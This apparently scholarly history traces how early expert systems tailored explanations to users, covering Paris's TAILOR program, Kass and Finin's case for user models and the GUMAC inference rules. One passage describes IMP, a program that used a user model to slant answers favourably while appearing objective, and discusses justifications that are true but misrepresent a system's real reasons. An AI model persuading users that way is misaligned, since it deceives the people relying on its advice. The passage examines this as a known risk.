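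*Britannica Junior* begins its description of the telephone with somebody speaking. The sound waves strike a disc and make it vibrate. As the disc moves inward, it presses grains of carbon together, which lets electricity pass through them more easily, and the current grows. As the disc springs back, the grains loosen and the current drops. The varying current runs down the line to an electromagnet in the receiver, which pulls on a second disc and makes it vibrate too. The description leaves out the housing because it plays no part in this process.

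Paris coded 14 of the 22 clauses in the junior entry as stating a cause and its effect (16 in a second version of the coding, a few pages later), against 5 of 13 in the adult one. She regarded the causal clauses in adult texts as justifications for a property just mentioned, as with the clamped disc. But *Collier's* also explains that current in the coil makes part of the receiver vibrate, which sets the air in the ear in motion, and this is a short account of how a receiver works. The two entries differ more in how they are organised than in whether they mention causes. It is also somewhat unclear how sharply the two groups divide, because Paris's *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988) gives no figure for "most" and does not mention a second coder.

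### The constituency schema and the process trace

Paris turned each way of writing into a procedure that a computer could follow. McKeown had already described the first, the constituency schema, in her own work on generating text:

1. Say what class of thing the object belongs to (optional).
2. Name its parts.
3. Describe each part in turn.
4. Add further facts about the whole object (optional).

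No existing schema fitted the texts for novices. Their clauses formed little more than a string of causes and effects, and a program cannot write from that pattern alone, because a detailed knowledge base holds far more causal links than a reader could use. Paris therefore wrote directions for moving through the knowledge base, which she called the process trace. The program first finds the main path, the chain of events that leads from the start (someone speaks) to the result (sound comes out at the other end). It searches backwards from the result and prefers causal links to links of timing, and links of timing to analogies. Then it writes the description:

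1. State the next link on the main path.
2. If the link has introduced a new part, give some of that part's properties (optional).
3. Mention an important side effect, if there is one (optional).
4. If the event consists of smaller events, go through them (optional).
5. Return to step 1.

In the junior telephone entry, the writer pauses to describe the carbon button (step 2) and splits the disc's vibration into a movement inward and a movement back (step 4).

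### Two lists instead of a grade

Paris combined the two procedures in TAILOR, a program that wrote descriptions of devices on request. It did not explain an expert system's reasoning, though Paris thought the approach would suit an expert system used for both teaching and solving problems. TAILOR took its facts from the knowledge base of RESEARCHER, a Columbia program that read patent abstracts, although people had entered some of those facts by hand.

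TAILOR's user model consisted of two lists, one of objects the user knew, such as microphones, and one of basic concepts the user understood, such as electricity. Knowing an object meant knowing what it was for and how its parts achieved that. Paris saw no way to replace the lists with a single grade, because knowledge of different devices cannot be ranked. Someone who knows about microphones is no more of an expert than someone who knows about telescopes. The lists also describe a specialist more accurately than a single number would, because they can record exactly which devices that person understands.

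TAILOR took the lists as input rather than working them out itself. Whenever it described an object, it added the object to the user's list, as if users always understood the descriptions. It kept no record of the questions, so it could not detect a repeated one. This weakness is relevant to Paris's later work with Johanna Moore on follow-up questions. In a later review, *Natural Language Processing and User Modeling*, Zukerman and Litman call the model rather coarse but sufficient for choosing between two kinds of description. They also point out that it could not represent a user's mistaken beliefs, a weakness it shared with overlay models.

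### Switching partway

TAILOR gave a user with an empty list the process trace wherever the knowledge base held a mechanism to trace. It chose the constituency schema if the user knew the object, the more general kind of object it belonged to, or at least half of the parts that mattered to how it worked. Within either procedure, the program checked the lists again at each part and could switch to the other procedure for that part alone. Paris had found this kind of switch in the *Encyclopedia of Chemical Technology*, where an entry on the infrared spectrometer lists the instrument's parts but ends by explaining how the detector works.

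One of her worked cases is a user who knows loudspeakers, understands electricity, and asks about the telephone. The two parts that matter to how a telephone works are the transmitter, which is a kind of microphone, and the receiver, which is a kind of loudspeaker. The user knows one of the two, which meets the threshold, so TAILOR begins with the constituency schema. It gives the telephone's purpose and names its parts, including the housing, cord and line. When it reaches the transmitter, it switches to the process trace because neither transmitters nor microphones are on the user's list. It explains that sound waves from speech hit the diaphragm and make it vibrate, and that the vibration varies the current. It then goes back to the parts and describes the receiver in a single sentence as a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm.

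Paris ran the case again with the threshold raised to more than half. The printed user model also omits electricity, although she describes it as unchanged. TAILOR now traced the whole telephone, from the speaker's voice through the line to the receiver, stopping to list the receiver's parts. It did not explain how the transmitter works, but offered to go on. The first version would suit users who can work out how the parts fit together, and the second would suit other users. Paris wrote that it was unclear which version was better, and that only testing could set the threshold.

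When an explanation of how a part works relied on a concept the user lacked, TAILOR described that part using the constituency schema and offered to explain the process afterwards. In one run, a user who knew amplifiers but no basic concepts asked about a radio transmitter. TAILOR listed resistors, a capacitor and a transistor, then offered to explain the oscillator, warning that the explanation might involve unfamiliar concepts. This was awkward because, by Paris's own account, a user with so little background is the least able to make sense of a list of parts.

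### What to tell, as well as how much

TAILOR's two descriptions of a microphone differ in ways that a detail setting could not produce. For someone who does not know microphones, the program explains that the diaphragm springs forward, the carbon granules pack together, their resistance falls and the current rises. For someone who does, it explains that the diaphragm is clamped at its edges and that the microphone has a cavity and a button to broaden its response. The second text is much shorter, but it contains facts that the first leaves out. Wallis and Shortliffe's setting could lengthen or shorten a chain of causes, but it could not replace the chain with a description of the parts. A designer therefore had to decide what kind of information a user was missing before deciding how much to give.

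Paris matched the kinds of description to readers in this way because she assumed that people want a description to help them understand how the device works. An expert already understands similar devices and can infer the process from the parts, so spelling it out adds nothing, but a novice has to be told it. Paris supported this with research in psychology, including a study by Lancaster and Kolodner which found that experts know more than novices about the causal connections between a device's parts.

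### Writers and readers

The encyclopedias show what writers did, but those writers may have misjudged their readers. Paris noted in a footnote to her thesis that nobody had run psychological experiments to confirm that writers choose a strategy by the reader's knowledge. She also wrote that her rule for choosing would need extensive testing to decide whether it was a good one. She did not try TAILOR's descriptions on readers.

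Her comparison also mixes differences in knowledge with other differences. Readers of junior encyclopedias are younger as well as less informed, and an adult who looks up "telephone" in *Collier's* is hardly an expert on telephones. The car manuals separate experts from novices much better, but mechanics consult manuals to repair engines, so the readers' goals differ too. She had chosen encyclopedias to avoid that problem. Some adult entries may also have left out the process because it appeared elsewhere. In her appendix, Paris quotes a *Britannica* passage on the parts of electric motors, and she notes in a footnote that another section explained how motors work.

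This evidence shows that descriptions of the same object can differ in kind, and TAILOR showed that a program could produce both kinds from one knowledge base. The evidence gives much weaker support to the rule that novices should be told about the process and experts about the parts. Paris expected the rule to reverse in some fields. A newcomer to a company might be satisfied to learn that it has a president, three vice-presidents and five managers, while someone who knows the company would want to know who reports to whom. Designers in each new field would have to find out which kind of information suits which users.

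## The 1988 argument that good explanations need a user model

BLAH, the Stanford prototype and TAILOR showed that a program could adjust an explanation to its reader, but not that it had to. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, argued for the stronger claim. Expert-systems researchers, they wrote, usually treated an explanation as whatever a system printed when somebody typed "why?". They thought this inadequate and turned to the philosophy of science for a better account. In outline, their argument runs:

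1. To explain something is to say it with the intention that a hearer will understand.
2. A speaker can do this without considering the hearer at all, so a system can produce explanations without a user model.
3. How good an explanation is depends on the effect one would expect it to have on the hearer.
4. That effect depends on the hearer's goals, beliefs and knowledge.
5. When users differ in these respects, a system therefore needs explicit user models to explain itself well to all of them.

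### Explaining as an act

The philosopher Carl Hempel had treated a scientific explanation as an argument that derives what is to be explained from general laws and particular facts. A MYCIN rule trace is similar, with a rule in place of the law. Whether such an argument is correct doesn't depend on who hears it. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, notes that Hempel knew people leave out what the questioner already knows, but Hempel's conditions for a correct explanation concerned only the argument.

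Kass and Finin relied instead on Peter Achinstein, whose 1983 book *The Nature of Explanation* begins with the act of explaining. He used a distinction from the philosopher of language J. L. Austin. When someone shouts "Stop!", uttering the word is a locutionary act, giving the command is an illocutionary act, and making the other person stop is a perlocutionary act. Achinstein considered explaining an illocutionary act. Like warning and promising, it depends on what the speaker is trying to do. In an example that Salmon repeats, a physician explains John's malaise by saying that he drank too much last night. If John's wife says the same words to criticise him, she is not explaining his malaise.

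In Kass and Finin's simplified version, a speaker explains to a hearer why something is so when three conditions hold:

- **Intentionality:** the speaker says the words with the intention that the hearer understand why it is so.
- **Correctness:** the speaker believes that the words give a correct answer to the question.
- **Instrumentality:** the speaker intends the words themselves to produce that knowledge in the hearer.

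The third condition rules out merely telling people where to find the answer. If a student asks why young children should not have tetracycline and a program prints the title of a textbook, it has not explained anything. None of the conditions requires the hearer to understand, or even to listen. Kass and Finin left out that requirement on purpose, because if an explanation had to be understood to count as one, no explanation could fail.

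The conditions are awkward to apply to a program, since it is unclear what it would mean for MYCIN to intend or believe something. Kass and Finin do not discuss this. One could attribute the intention to the designer, and the rest of the argument would still hold, because it concerns the explanation's effect on the reader.

### What a why-question leaves out

A priest once asked the imprisoned bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. "Well," Sutton replied, "that's where the money is." The priest, who was trying to reform him, presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

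The philosophers Alan Garfinkel and Bas van Fraassen held that a why-question is always asked relative to a set of alternatives, which van Fraassen called its contrast class. Kass and Finin show that the priest's question has three possible contrast classes, depending on which word is stressed. If the stress is on "banks", the alternatives are other places to rob, and Sutton's reply fits. If it is on "rob", the alternatives are other ways of getting money, and he could have said that he disliked working. If it is on "you", the alternatives are other people, and he could have said that his wife refused to do it.

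Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines a why-question *Q* as a triple ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩, where *P* is the topic (the fact in question), *X* is the contrast class, and *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. The relevance relation can vary even when the topic does not. Asked why blood circulates through the body, one person might give a cause (the heart pumps it through the arteries) and another a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues). Someone who answers "because *A*" asserts that *P* is true, that the other members of *X* are false, that *A* is true, and that *A* is relevant in the sense *R* requires. The wording of the question seldom specifies *X* and *R*, so they depend on the context, which for van Fraassen includes background knowledge that varies with who is asking and who is listening.

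A question about tetracycline could be just as ambiguous. Someone who asks why a child should not have it may want to know why another antibiotic is better, or why a child can't have a drug that an adult with the same infection would get. Only the second question calls for an answer about the drug's effect on growing teeth. A speaker would often show which question was meant by stressing a word, but a user who types WHY can't do that.

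According to Kass and Finin, explaining involves choosing an answer from the right set of alternatives, called the contrast class, and denying the others. Most expert systems could not do this because they recorded the rules they had used but not the alternatives. XPLAIN and its successor did somewhat better because they recorded alternative methods and could explain why they had used one rather than another. A user model could help a system work out which question the user was asking.

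This is a little hard to reconcile with the claim that a system can explain without considering the hearer. If the contrast class is part of the question, a system that ignores the hearer may answer the wrong question. Still, its designers can choose one reading in advance, as MYCIN's did with WHY, and that reading will sometimes be right.

Some philosophers doubt that contrast classes are needed. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, a discussion article posted online in 2022, argues that a question about a contrast and a plain question about a fact can and should be analysed as equivalent. This dispute is about how to analyse the question, so a program would still have to work out whether the person was asking about the drug or the child.

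### Explaining and justifying

Achinstein, Garfinkel and van Fraassen wrote about scientific explanation, which deals with things that are true. Expert systems also give advice and uncertain diagnoses, so Kass and Finin separated explaining from justifying. A speaker who explains something intends the hearer to know why it is so, while a speaker who justifies it intends only that the hearer accept a statement as support for it. To justify, the speaker must believe that the statement is evidence but need not believe that it is the correct answer.

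By this test, much of what expert systems printed as explanation was justification. If MYCIN reached a certainty factor of 0.56 for *Neisseria*, printing Rule 009 could support that conclusion but could not explain why the organism was *Neisseria*, because the organism might be something else. Advice to buy shares in growing companies also needs justification.

Swartout had used "justification" differently, to mean the medical reasons behind a program's step. A rule stated without those reasons is not a justification in his sense, but it can be one in Kass and Finin's if the speaker offers it as evidence.

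### Three criteria for a good explanation

Kass and Finin judged the quality of an explanation by its expected effect in context rather than its actual effect, since a good explanation is still good even if the hearer was not paying attention.

Achinstein had also separated correct explanations from good ones. As Salmon describes his view, a correct explanation may be beyond the listeners or fail to address what interests them. A particular kind of explanation suits an audience if they do not already understand the matter in that way, some answer would enable them to, they are interested in understanding it that way, and doing so would be valuable to them. It is enough for the explainer to have reasonable grounds for believing all this. Such beliefs about what an audience understands and cares about are close to a user model. But Kass and Finin thought "interesting" and "valuable" were as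 hard to define as "good", so they proposed three criteria that could guide a program.

**Relevance.** Kass and Finin took two standards for explanations from the maxims that the philosopher H. P. Grice said people follow when they cooperate in conversation. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, which for an explanation means addressing the hearer's current goals. The maxim of quantity is to be as informative as necessary but no more. A good explanation therefore serves those goals as fully as possible and leaves out details that might confuse the hearer.

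A user's goals extend beyond the immediate question. In their 1989 article, Kass and Finin imagine a traveller at a station who needs to catch a plane at 5:15 and asks for the next train to the airport. If no train will get there in time, a cooperative attendant says so and perhaps suggests another route. To give relevant answers like this, a system needs to know the user's immediate and higher goals, their preferences, and how they plan to achieve those goals, including any mistakes in the plan.

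**Convincingness** is a criterion for justifications, and it depends on both the soundness of the argument and whether the user will accept it. Kass and Finin judge soundness independently of the user, ranking deductive arguments above inductive ones, highly certain inferences above questionable ones, and scientific arguments above analogies and examples. To predict whether the user will accept an argument, the system needs to know which premises they believe and what kinds of reasoning they consider valid. An analogy from strong premises may convince someone who is happy with analogies more than a deduction from weak premises would.

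**Understandability.** Here Kass and Finin list five features. The table pairs each with the facts about the user that it calls for.

| Feature | What a good explanation does | What the system needs to know about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Uses a type of explanation the user can follow. For a light switch, this could be the physics, a comparison with flowing water, or a sequence of events | How much they know about the subject |
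| Economy | Gives no more information than necessary, in as few words as possible | What they want to find out and what they already know |
| Organisation | Avoids large amounts of detail, groups related points and makes its structure clear | Which points interest them and how well they can follow an argument |
| Familiarity | Uses terms the user knows, explains the others and omits steps the user can supply | Which concepts, terms and reasoning steps they know |
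| Processing requirements | Takes little work to read and little work to see what the speaker meant | How well they draw inferences and fill in gaps |

The features can conflict. Explaining unfamiliar terms makes a text longer, so there is a trade-off between economy and familiarity for novices that doesn't arise for experts. A short text can also take more work to understand than a long one. "Tetracycline is a chelating agent" is quick to read, but the reader has to infer how this relates to children's teeth.

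Kass and Finin suggested that processing requirements could serve as a single measure of understandability, since the other features affect how much work the user has to do. But processing requirements were also the hardest feature for a program to assess, because estimating them would take a psychological model of the user. In their survey of the same year, Kass and Finin wrote that such modelling seemed a long way off. Cognitive scientists were still studying how people learn to use a four-function calculator.

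### The condition on the conclusion

Not every system needs an explicit user model. If the expected users have similar beliefs and intentions, Kass and Finin say, designers can build suitable assumptions into the explanation facility, and an implicit user model is enough. A version of MYCIN used only by specialists in infectious disease might be one example. If users vary in their knowledge and goals, as in tutoring programs, help systems and investment advice systems, the facility needs explicit models to produce good explanations for all of them.

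The claim is stronger in the paper's abstract, where individual user models are essential when users vary, than in its main argument, which is for explicit models. A stereotype of a group of users is an explicit model but not an individual one. Differences among users show at most that some part of the explanation should vary with them, not that the system needs a separate model of each person.

Kass and Finin objected to stereotypes mainly because building them by hand is tedious and error-prone, and could take longer than building the knowledge base itself. They proposed inferring each user's beliefs from the conversation instead. But they recommended that a practical system start with some explicit information, such as a generic model of the average user, and refine it as the conversation went on.

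The 1988 paper argued that explanations written for the average user would not be enough. In its example, a knowledgeable investor and a novice receive the same advice for the same reasons. An explanation written for the knowledgeable investor would use terms the novice did not know and omit steps the novice needed. The knowledgeable investor would probably understand an explanation written for the novice, but might skip some or all of it because of its length. Most people fall between these extremes, but where users vary a lot, an explanation for the average user would often be worse than it could be.

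This case is weaker than it looks, because leaving a novice unable to understand the advice is worse than wasting some of a knowledgeable investor's time. A designer who could write only one text would therefore do better to write it for novices and make it easy to skim than to aim it at the average user. Such a text would be too long for some people, as Kass and Finin's example shows, but novices could understand it.

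### Convincing people and telling them the truth

Users may accept a justification that is not the soundest one available or that leaves out the system's main reasons. Suppose an investment program recommends a fund mostly because its fees are low, but tells a user who dislikes tobacco only that the fund avoids tobacco companies. That statement is true and supports the recommendation, so it meets all of Kass and Finin's conditions for justifying. It may well convince the user, but it gives the wrong impression of how the program reached its advice.

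The conditions require a speaker who justifies a claim to believe that the statement offered really supports it, so a program could not properly cite a user's false belief just because it pointed to the right conclusion. But they do not require a justification to report the reasoning behind the advice. Grice also had a maxim of quality, that speakers should say only what they believe to be true. Kass and Finin use it to infer what users believe from what they say, but do not list it among the standards for a system's explanations.

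Kass and Finin knew that a user model could be used to persuade. Their survey describes IMP, Anthony Jameson's program for answering questions about an apartment. When given a bias in the apartment's favour, IMP volunteered related facts that made the apartment look good and softened its drawbacks with qualifications. Before replying, it used its user model to estimate how the answer would affect the user's opinion. Kass and Finin describe IMP as aiming to be cooperative and biased "while appearing to be objective". They thought this kind of consultation, with an electronic salesman for example, needed an even deeper user model than honest advice did. They also considered it very difficult and of little practical use at the time.

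Philosophers had found a related problem in van Fraassen's theory, which puts no formal restriction on the relevance relation. In Salmon's example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. An astrologer answers with a true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth, which, according to astrological theory, implies that he would die on that day. Van Fraassen evaluates an answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. The astrologer's answer scores highest on all three. Van Fraassen did say that scientific explanations must draw on science, but he did not include this in his formal definition. Salmon and Philip Kitcher concluded that the theory needed an objective account of relevance.

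A system that took its standard of relevance from the user could go wrong in the same way, by giving astrological reasons to people who believe in astrology. Kass and Finin partly avoid this problem because they treat soundness as independent of the user, but they give no rule for cases where soundness and acceptance conflict. A safer design would consider only sound arguments that reflect the system's actual reasons, and use the user model to choose among them.

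### Other ways to serve different users

Even if the quality of an explanation depends on the user, the system does not necessarily have to store information about the user. Whether a shoe fits depends on the foot, but a shop can put out several sizes and let customers try them on. An expert system could likewise offer a short answer with optional detail, a choice of versions, or the chance to ask further questions. Users would then draw on what they know about themselves to choose what suits them.

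Optional detail works well for unfamiliar terms. If an explanation uses ten technical terms and each user may or may not know each one, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations. A program can generate text for each combination from an overlay model, so nobody has to write 1,024 versions. Ten optional definitions, one for each term, also cover every combination, and they require no record of the user.

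A choice of versions could also handle some differences in kind. TAILOR, for instance, could have offered both kinds of description and let the user choose. Kass and Finin accept part of this point in their 1989 article. They say that where the range of interaction is limited, techniques such as menus are easier to build and quite effective, and a user model may not be worth the effort.

These alternatives work only if people can tell what they need. A student who is sure that tetracycline harms children's kidneys has no reason to open a note about teeth. Someone who would reject one of the system's premises may not discover this from a list of versions. Kass and Finin, like Rich, doubted that people could accurately report what they know. MYCIN's detail setting was seldom used, which gives some reason to doubt that users would use the options well.

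The argument therefore holds only if users cannot or will not select what suits them. This is more plausible when users have misconceptions they are unaware of than when they meet unfamiliar words. Kass and Finin's example also relies partly on the user's responses. They say that the explanation for the novice investor would work best in pieces, so that the system could check that the user had understood each one before going on.

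### When the model is wrong

A user model can also make explanations worse. Kass and Finin use the term "penalty for error" for the harm caused by a mistaken model. When the penalty is low, they expected the user and system to correct mistakes during the conversation. They cite Rich's observation that users who do not understand or agree with a response will ask about its terms or keep returning to the same issue, which the system can take as a sign that its model is wrong. Their example of a high penalty is a program that translates diplomatic messages, which could cause serious problems if it missed one of the sender's intended meanings.

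They concluded that user models were practical only where the penalty was low. Elsewhere, they argued, the user should remain responsible for making sure communication succeeds, and the model should play "at most a secondary role". Their survey adds that the penalty tends to be highest when the system alone has this responsibility, because the user cannot interrupt and correct it. They give MYCIN as an example of such a system. Expert-system explanation began with medical advice. If a physician's misunderstanding could harm a patient, medical advice was by their own standards a doubtful place to depend on a user model.

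Also, conversation can correct a mistake only if someone notices it. A novice who gets an explanation meant for an expert will probably object, but a user of BLAH could not see that the program had removed a step.

Kass and Finin do not say how accurate a model has to be, but a rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a fraction *n* of users are novices and the rest are knowledgeable. A fixed text written for novices costs each knowledgeable user an amount *a* in wasted time and costs novices nothing. A tailoring system gives the right text to most people but the wrong one to a fraction *e* of each group, and a novice who gets the experts' text loses a larger amount, *b*. The average loss is (1 − *n*)*a* with the fixed text and *e*[*nb* + (1 − *n*)*a*] with tailoring. Tailoring is therefore better only if:

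> *e* < (1 − *n*)*a* / [*nb* + (1 − *n*)*a*]

If half the users are novices and *b* is four times *a*, the system must misjudge fewer than 20% of all users. If 80% are novices, the limit falls to about 6%. These limits leave out the cost of building the model, and they would be higher if users could easily correct a wrong choice.

The values of *a* and *b* are invented, and real ones would have been hard to get. Kass and Finin wrote that there was no objective way to determine which of two explanations was better. As a partial test, they suggested checking whether an explanation helped users complete their task faster or with less effort. They could have used this test to compare tailored and fixed explanations, but the paper has no experiment with users. Its sample explanations for the two investors only illustrate what a system could produce. Their program, GUMAC, built models of users'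 beliefs but had no component for generating explanations.

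## Working out what a user knows from the conversation, 1987–1991

Kass and Finin had argued for user models, but the practical problem of how to get them remained. Writing the models by hand was slow, and questioning users, as UMFE did, was slow and unreliable.

Finin and Drager (1986), from the same research group, described in *GUMS 1* a general user-modelling program that other systems could consult. It combined stereotypes with rules about which terms go together. One sample rule assumes that a user who understands "RAM" also understands "ROM", unless there is evidence against it. Another treats it as certain that anyone who understands "IBM PC" understands "PC". If new evidence contradicted a certainty rather than an assumption, the stereotype was wrong and the user needed a new one. Such rules let a system infer a lot from little evidence, but a designer has to write them term by term,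 and rules about computer memory don't help a system that advises on pensions.

Kass, then a doctoral student, looked for rules that would work in any subject because they were about conversation itself. In his approach, called implicit acquisition, a system infers its user model from what users say and do, without asking them what they know. Kass and Finin call this "eavesdropping" on the consultation.

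### Calls to a radio show

Kass developed the rules by studying close to 100 calls to *Harry Gross: Speaking about Your Money*, a radio show broadcast in Philadelphia in February 1982. Kass thought the calls resembled consultations with a computer, because the expert could rely only on what the callers said and had usually never spoken to them before. Some callers knew a lot about investing and others almost nothing.

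The expert also had some stereotypes, for instance that widows seldom knew about investments other than those a bank sells. These let him judge a caller's knowledge faster than Kass's rules could, but they would have been useless outside finance.

In *Rules for the Implicit Acquisition of Knowledge About the User*, Kass and Finin (1987) published eight of the 18 rules Kass eventually developed for inferring what a user knows. They then built GUMAC (General User Model Acquisition Component) around the approach. It worked alongside an expert system that gave investment advice, and drew on the conversation, that system's knowledge base and whatever it had already inferred about the user.

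### Five of the rules

The adviser's knowledge base had two parts. One defined concepts and their properties, known in GUMAC as roles. For example, a stock is a kind of equity (a share in the ownership of something), and one of its roles is its dividend. The other part held plans for reaching goals, such as working out a user's yearly income by adding up earnings, retirement income, the spouse's income and investment income.

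Three of the main rules come from Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation and apply only if the user is cooperating. In the simplified notation below, U is the user, "bel" means "believes", and ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

**Direct statement** rests on the maxim of quality, to say only what one believes. If the user tells the system *P*, GUMAC infers that the user believes *P*:

> tell(U, *P*) → bel(U, *P*)

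**Relevancy** rests on the maxim of relation, to be relevant. If the user says *P* while the system is pursuing goal *G*, GUMAC infers that the user thinks saying *P* helps to achieve *G*:

> tell(U, *P*) ∧ current-goal(*G*) → bel(U, subgoal(tell(U, *P*), *G*))

**Sufficiency** rests on the maxim of quantity, to say enough but no more. It applies when the user fails to do something, *X*, that the goal requires. GUMAC then infers that the user does not know the goal, does not see that *X* matters to it, thinks the system can manage without *X*, or does not think they can do *X*:

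> needed(*X*, *G*) ∧ ¬do(U, *X*) → ¬bel(U, current-goal(*G*)) ∨ ¬bel(U, subgoal(*X*, *G*)) ∨ bel(U, achievable-without(*G*, *X*)) ∨ ¬bel(U, can-do(U, *X*))

The other two rules extend the model by comparing it with the knowledge base. Under **inheritance**, a user who believes that *A* is a kind of *B*, and that *B* has a certain role, also believes that *A* has it:

> bel(U, isa(*A*, *B*)) ∧ bel(U, role(*B*, *R*)) → bel(U, role(*A*, *R*))

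Under **concept generalization**, a user who knows three concepts that the system files under a fourth also knows the fourth, and knows that the three belong to it:

> bel(U, concept(*A*)) ∧ bel(U, concept(*B*)) ∧ bel(U, concept(*C*)) ∧ isa(*A*, *D*) ∧ isa(*B*, *D*) ∧ isa(*C*, *D*) → bel(U, concept(*D*)) ∧ bel(U, isa(*A*, *D*)) ∧ bel(U, isa(*B*, *D*)) ∧ bel(U, isa(*C*, *D*))

Suppose the adviser asks about current investments and the user answers, "I have a $10,000 T-Bill at 7-1/2% interest." (A T-Bill, or Treasury bill, is a short-term loan to the United States government.) The direct statement rule records that the user believes this statement. It also breaks the statement into smaller beliefs, recording that the user knows the concepts of a Treasury bill, an interest rate, a face value, a percentage and a dollar, and knows that Treasury bills have interest rates and face values. Knowing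 a concept here means only knowing something about it.

From the relevancy rule, GUMAC also infers that the user thinks mentioning the bill helps to answer the question. If the adviser also needed the bill's due date, the sufficiency rule would give four possible reasons why the user left it out. GUMAC would need a further belief to use inheritance. If the model already showed that the user counts Treasury bills as debt securities and knows that debt securities have a due date, GUMAC could infer that the user knows Treasury bills have one. Concept generalization would not apply yet, because it needs more than one kind of security.

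### Two investors with the same finances

In Kass and Finin's example, two investors each have $10,000 in a savings account and want to know where to put it. Their finances are identical, and the adviser recommends growth stocks to both.

The knowledgeable investor begins by listing his investments: a $40,000 certificate of deposit, a $10,000 Treasury bill, $14,000 in savings, 200 shares of AT&T and $1,000 in a checking account. He gives the interest rates on the certificate and the bill, and the price he paid for the shares. The two conversations differ most clearly when the adviser turns to income and obligations.

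| | Knowledgeable investor | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Reply about yearly income | His salary ($35,000), his wife's ($15,000) and $5,000 from investments | His salary only |
| How the system learns of his wife's salary | He volunteers it | It asks whether he is married, whether she works and what she earns |
| How it learns of his loans and dependents | One question about obligations | A separate question about each |
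| Questions on income and obligations | 2 | 6 |
| Reasoning he seems to know | How to work out income and obligations, and what follows from them | Little beyond the separate facts he supplied |
| What his explanation should cover | The choice of investment | His income, cash and risk needs, then the choice of investment |

GUMAC uses the relevancy rule to infer that the first investor knows what goes into yearly income and obligations. It uses a related rule to infer that a user who knows every step he must take in a plan also knows the plan's goal. GUMAC therefore concludes that the first investor knows how the adviser works out how much income he needs from his investments, how much risk he can accept and how easily he must be able to turn his investments into cash (liquidity). For the novice, the sufficiency rule marks gaps in his knowledge where he left out something the system needed.

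The explanation for the first investor can go straight to the choice of security. It describes a search for the highest return that meets his income, liquidity and risk needs. Because he can accept high risk, the system rules out debt securities and looks for an equity. Real estate is not gaining value well, which leaves stocks, and among these the system prefers companies with high growth potential. The user model doesn't show that he knows the term "debt security", so the explanation gives bank securities and Treasury bills as examples. He had mentioned a Treasury bill but never "bank securities". GUMAC inferred that he knew that concept from his savings account, checking account and certificate of deposit.

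The novice must be told how the system worked out his needs before it chose a security. Kass and Finin give the part of this explanation that covers income. He has no dependents or large loans, so he has few obligations, which the explanation defines as things he will need to pay for. His and his wife's earnings, together with their current investments, are more than enough to meet these obligations, so his new investment does not have to bring in a regular income, such as interest payments.

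The example shows how a few answers could lead to quite different explanations, but some of its inferences rest on weak evidence. Anyone who has applied for a mortgage has had to list a spouse's salary and any loans, and could do the same here without knowing how these affect the risk an investor can take. The first explanation also uses the word "liquidity", which the investor never used. The evidence that the other investor is a novice is weaker still, because he was asked for *his* yearly income and gave it, as an experienced investor might have done.

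### What the program could do

GUMAC's rules ran on a computer, but the program could not read English, so a person first translated each sentence into a formal notation. Writing a program to do this would have taken too long. The adviser had limited knowledge, so the conversations were short. Kass and Finin expected longer ones to give GUMAC more evidence.

GUMAC did not generate explanations, so they wrote the samples themselves. They thought it would take little work to connect GUMAC to an explanation generator that Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris were then building. The example therefore demonstrates only how GUMAC turned translated sentences into a list of beliefs. GUMAC had not yet been connected to programs for understanding the user's English or writing a suitable explanation.

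Hand translation also removed a source of error. When a caller said "I have $40,000 in money market", Kass's notation represented the statement as an investment with an investor, an instrument and an amount. He warned against reading much into these labels, because the caller might have no general idea of a financial instrument and know only that the money was in a particular place.

### How the rules go wrong

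The rules are defaults that GUMAC should abandon when there is contrary evidence. Kass and Finin say that every rule has exceptions, some easy to find, and that people make the same kind of mistakes about one another. Several of the radio calls show how such mistakes can happen.

One caller said she had "$40,000 in money market" and added that "a $10,000 money market" was coming due. She meant certificates issued by a bank, and did not know that the term covered other securities. Under the direct statement rule, the system would conclude that she knew about money market securities because she had used the term. Another of Kass's rules lets the system infer from an ambiguous statement that the speaker is unaware of at least one of the other meanings. This rule helps only if the system notices the ambiguity, which in this call became apparent only with the second remark.

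Another caller referred to Bache and Company as a major bank, and the expert replied that it was a broker. GUMAC could represent this kind of mistake because its models could connect concepts in ways the knowledge base did not. It still had part of the weakness of an overlay model, because it could not represent concepts that were missing from the knowledge base.

Volunteering information does not always show knowledge, either. A woman who had just retired asked how she should take a supplementary annuity. She mentioned her pension, her social security and where the annuity came from, but the expert needed only the lump sum and the monthly payment, and cut her off once he had them. By the relevancy rule, she believed all of it mattered, so she did not know how to make the decision. The knowledgeable investor's extra details counted as evidence of his knowledge because they matched the system's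 plan.

A user's silence is even harder to interpret. Kass considered a stricter version of the sufficiency rule, reasoning that a fully cooperative user who lacked a figure would say so. He decided not to rely on it because people are reluctant to show their ignorance. They may also leave things out to protect their privacy or because typing is tedious.

Another rule treats a questionable decision as a sign of missing knowledge. One caller had $10,000 in a savings fund, which at the time paid much less than a money market fund. Under the rule, a system would conclude that she did not know the reasoning against keeping the money there. When the expert asked why she kept so much in the fund, she said that her health was uncertain and she might need the money. He still told her to move most of it, and he may have been right, but a system using only the rule would have missed her reason. Kass's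 version of the rule assumes that the system's knowledge is always correct and complete.

Kass also extended the direct statement rule to the system's own statements, so the model would record the user as believing whatever the system told them. TAILOR had treated its descriptions in a similar way. This is risky for an explanation facility because if a novice did not follow an explanation and did not say so, the model would list the material as known, and later explanations would leave it out.

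Kass and Finin do not report how often the rules' conclusions matched what people knew. Kass continued the work, and in 1991 he argued that other implicit methods drew either too few inferences to be useful or too many to be trusted. GUMAC's rules were meant to fall in between. He again illustrated them with two long conversations between users and an investment adviser, from which GUMAC built extensive models of the users' beliefs about the topics discussed.

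### Inferring expertise from LISP programs

Users also reveal what they know through their work. Mastaglio's doctoral thesis, *A User Modelling Approach for Computer-Based Critiquing* (1990), applied implicit acquisition to LISP-CRITIC, a University of Colorado program that read people's LISP code and suggested improvements. Mastaglio adapted some of the methods of Kass, an outside reader of the thesis, using the programmer's actions in place of sentences.

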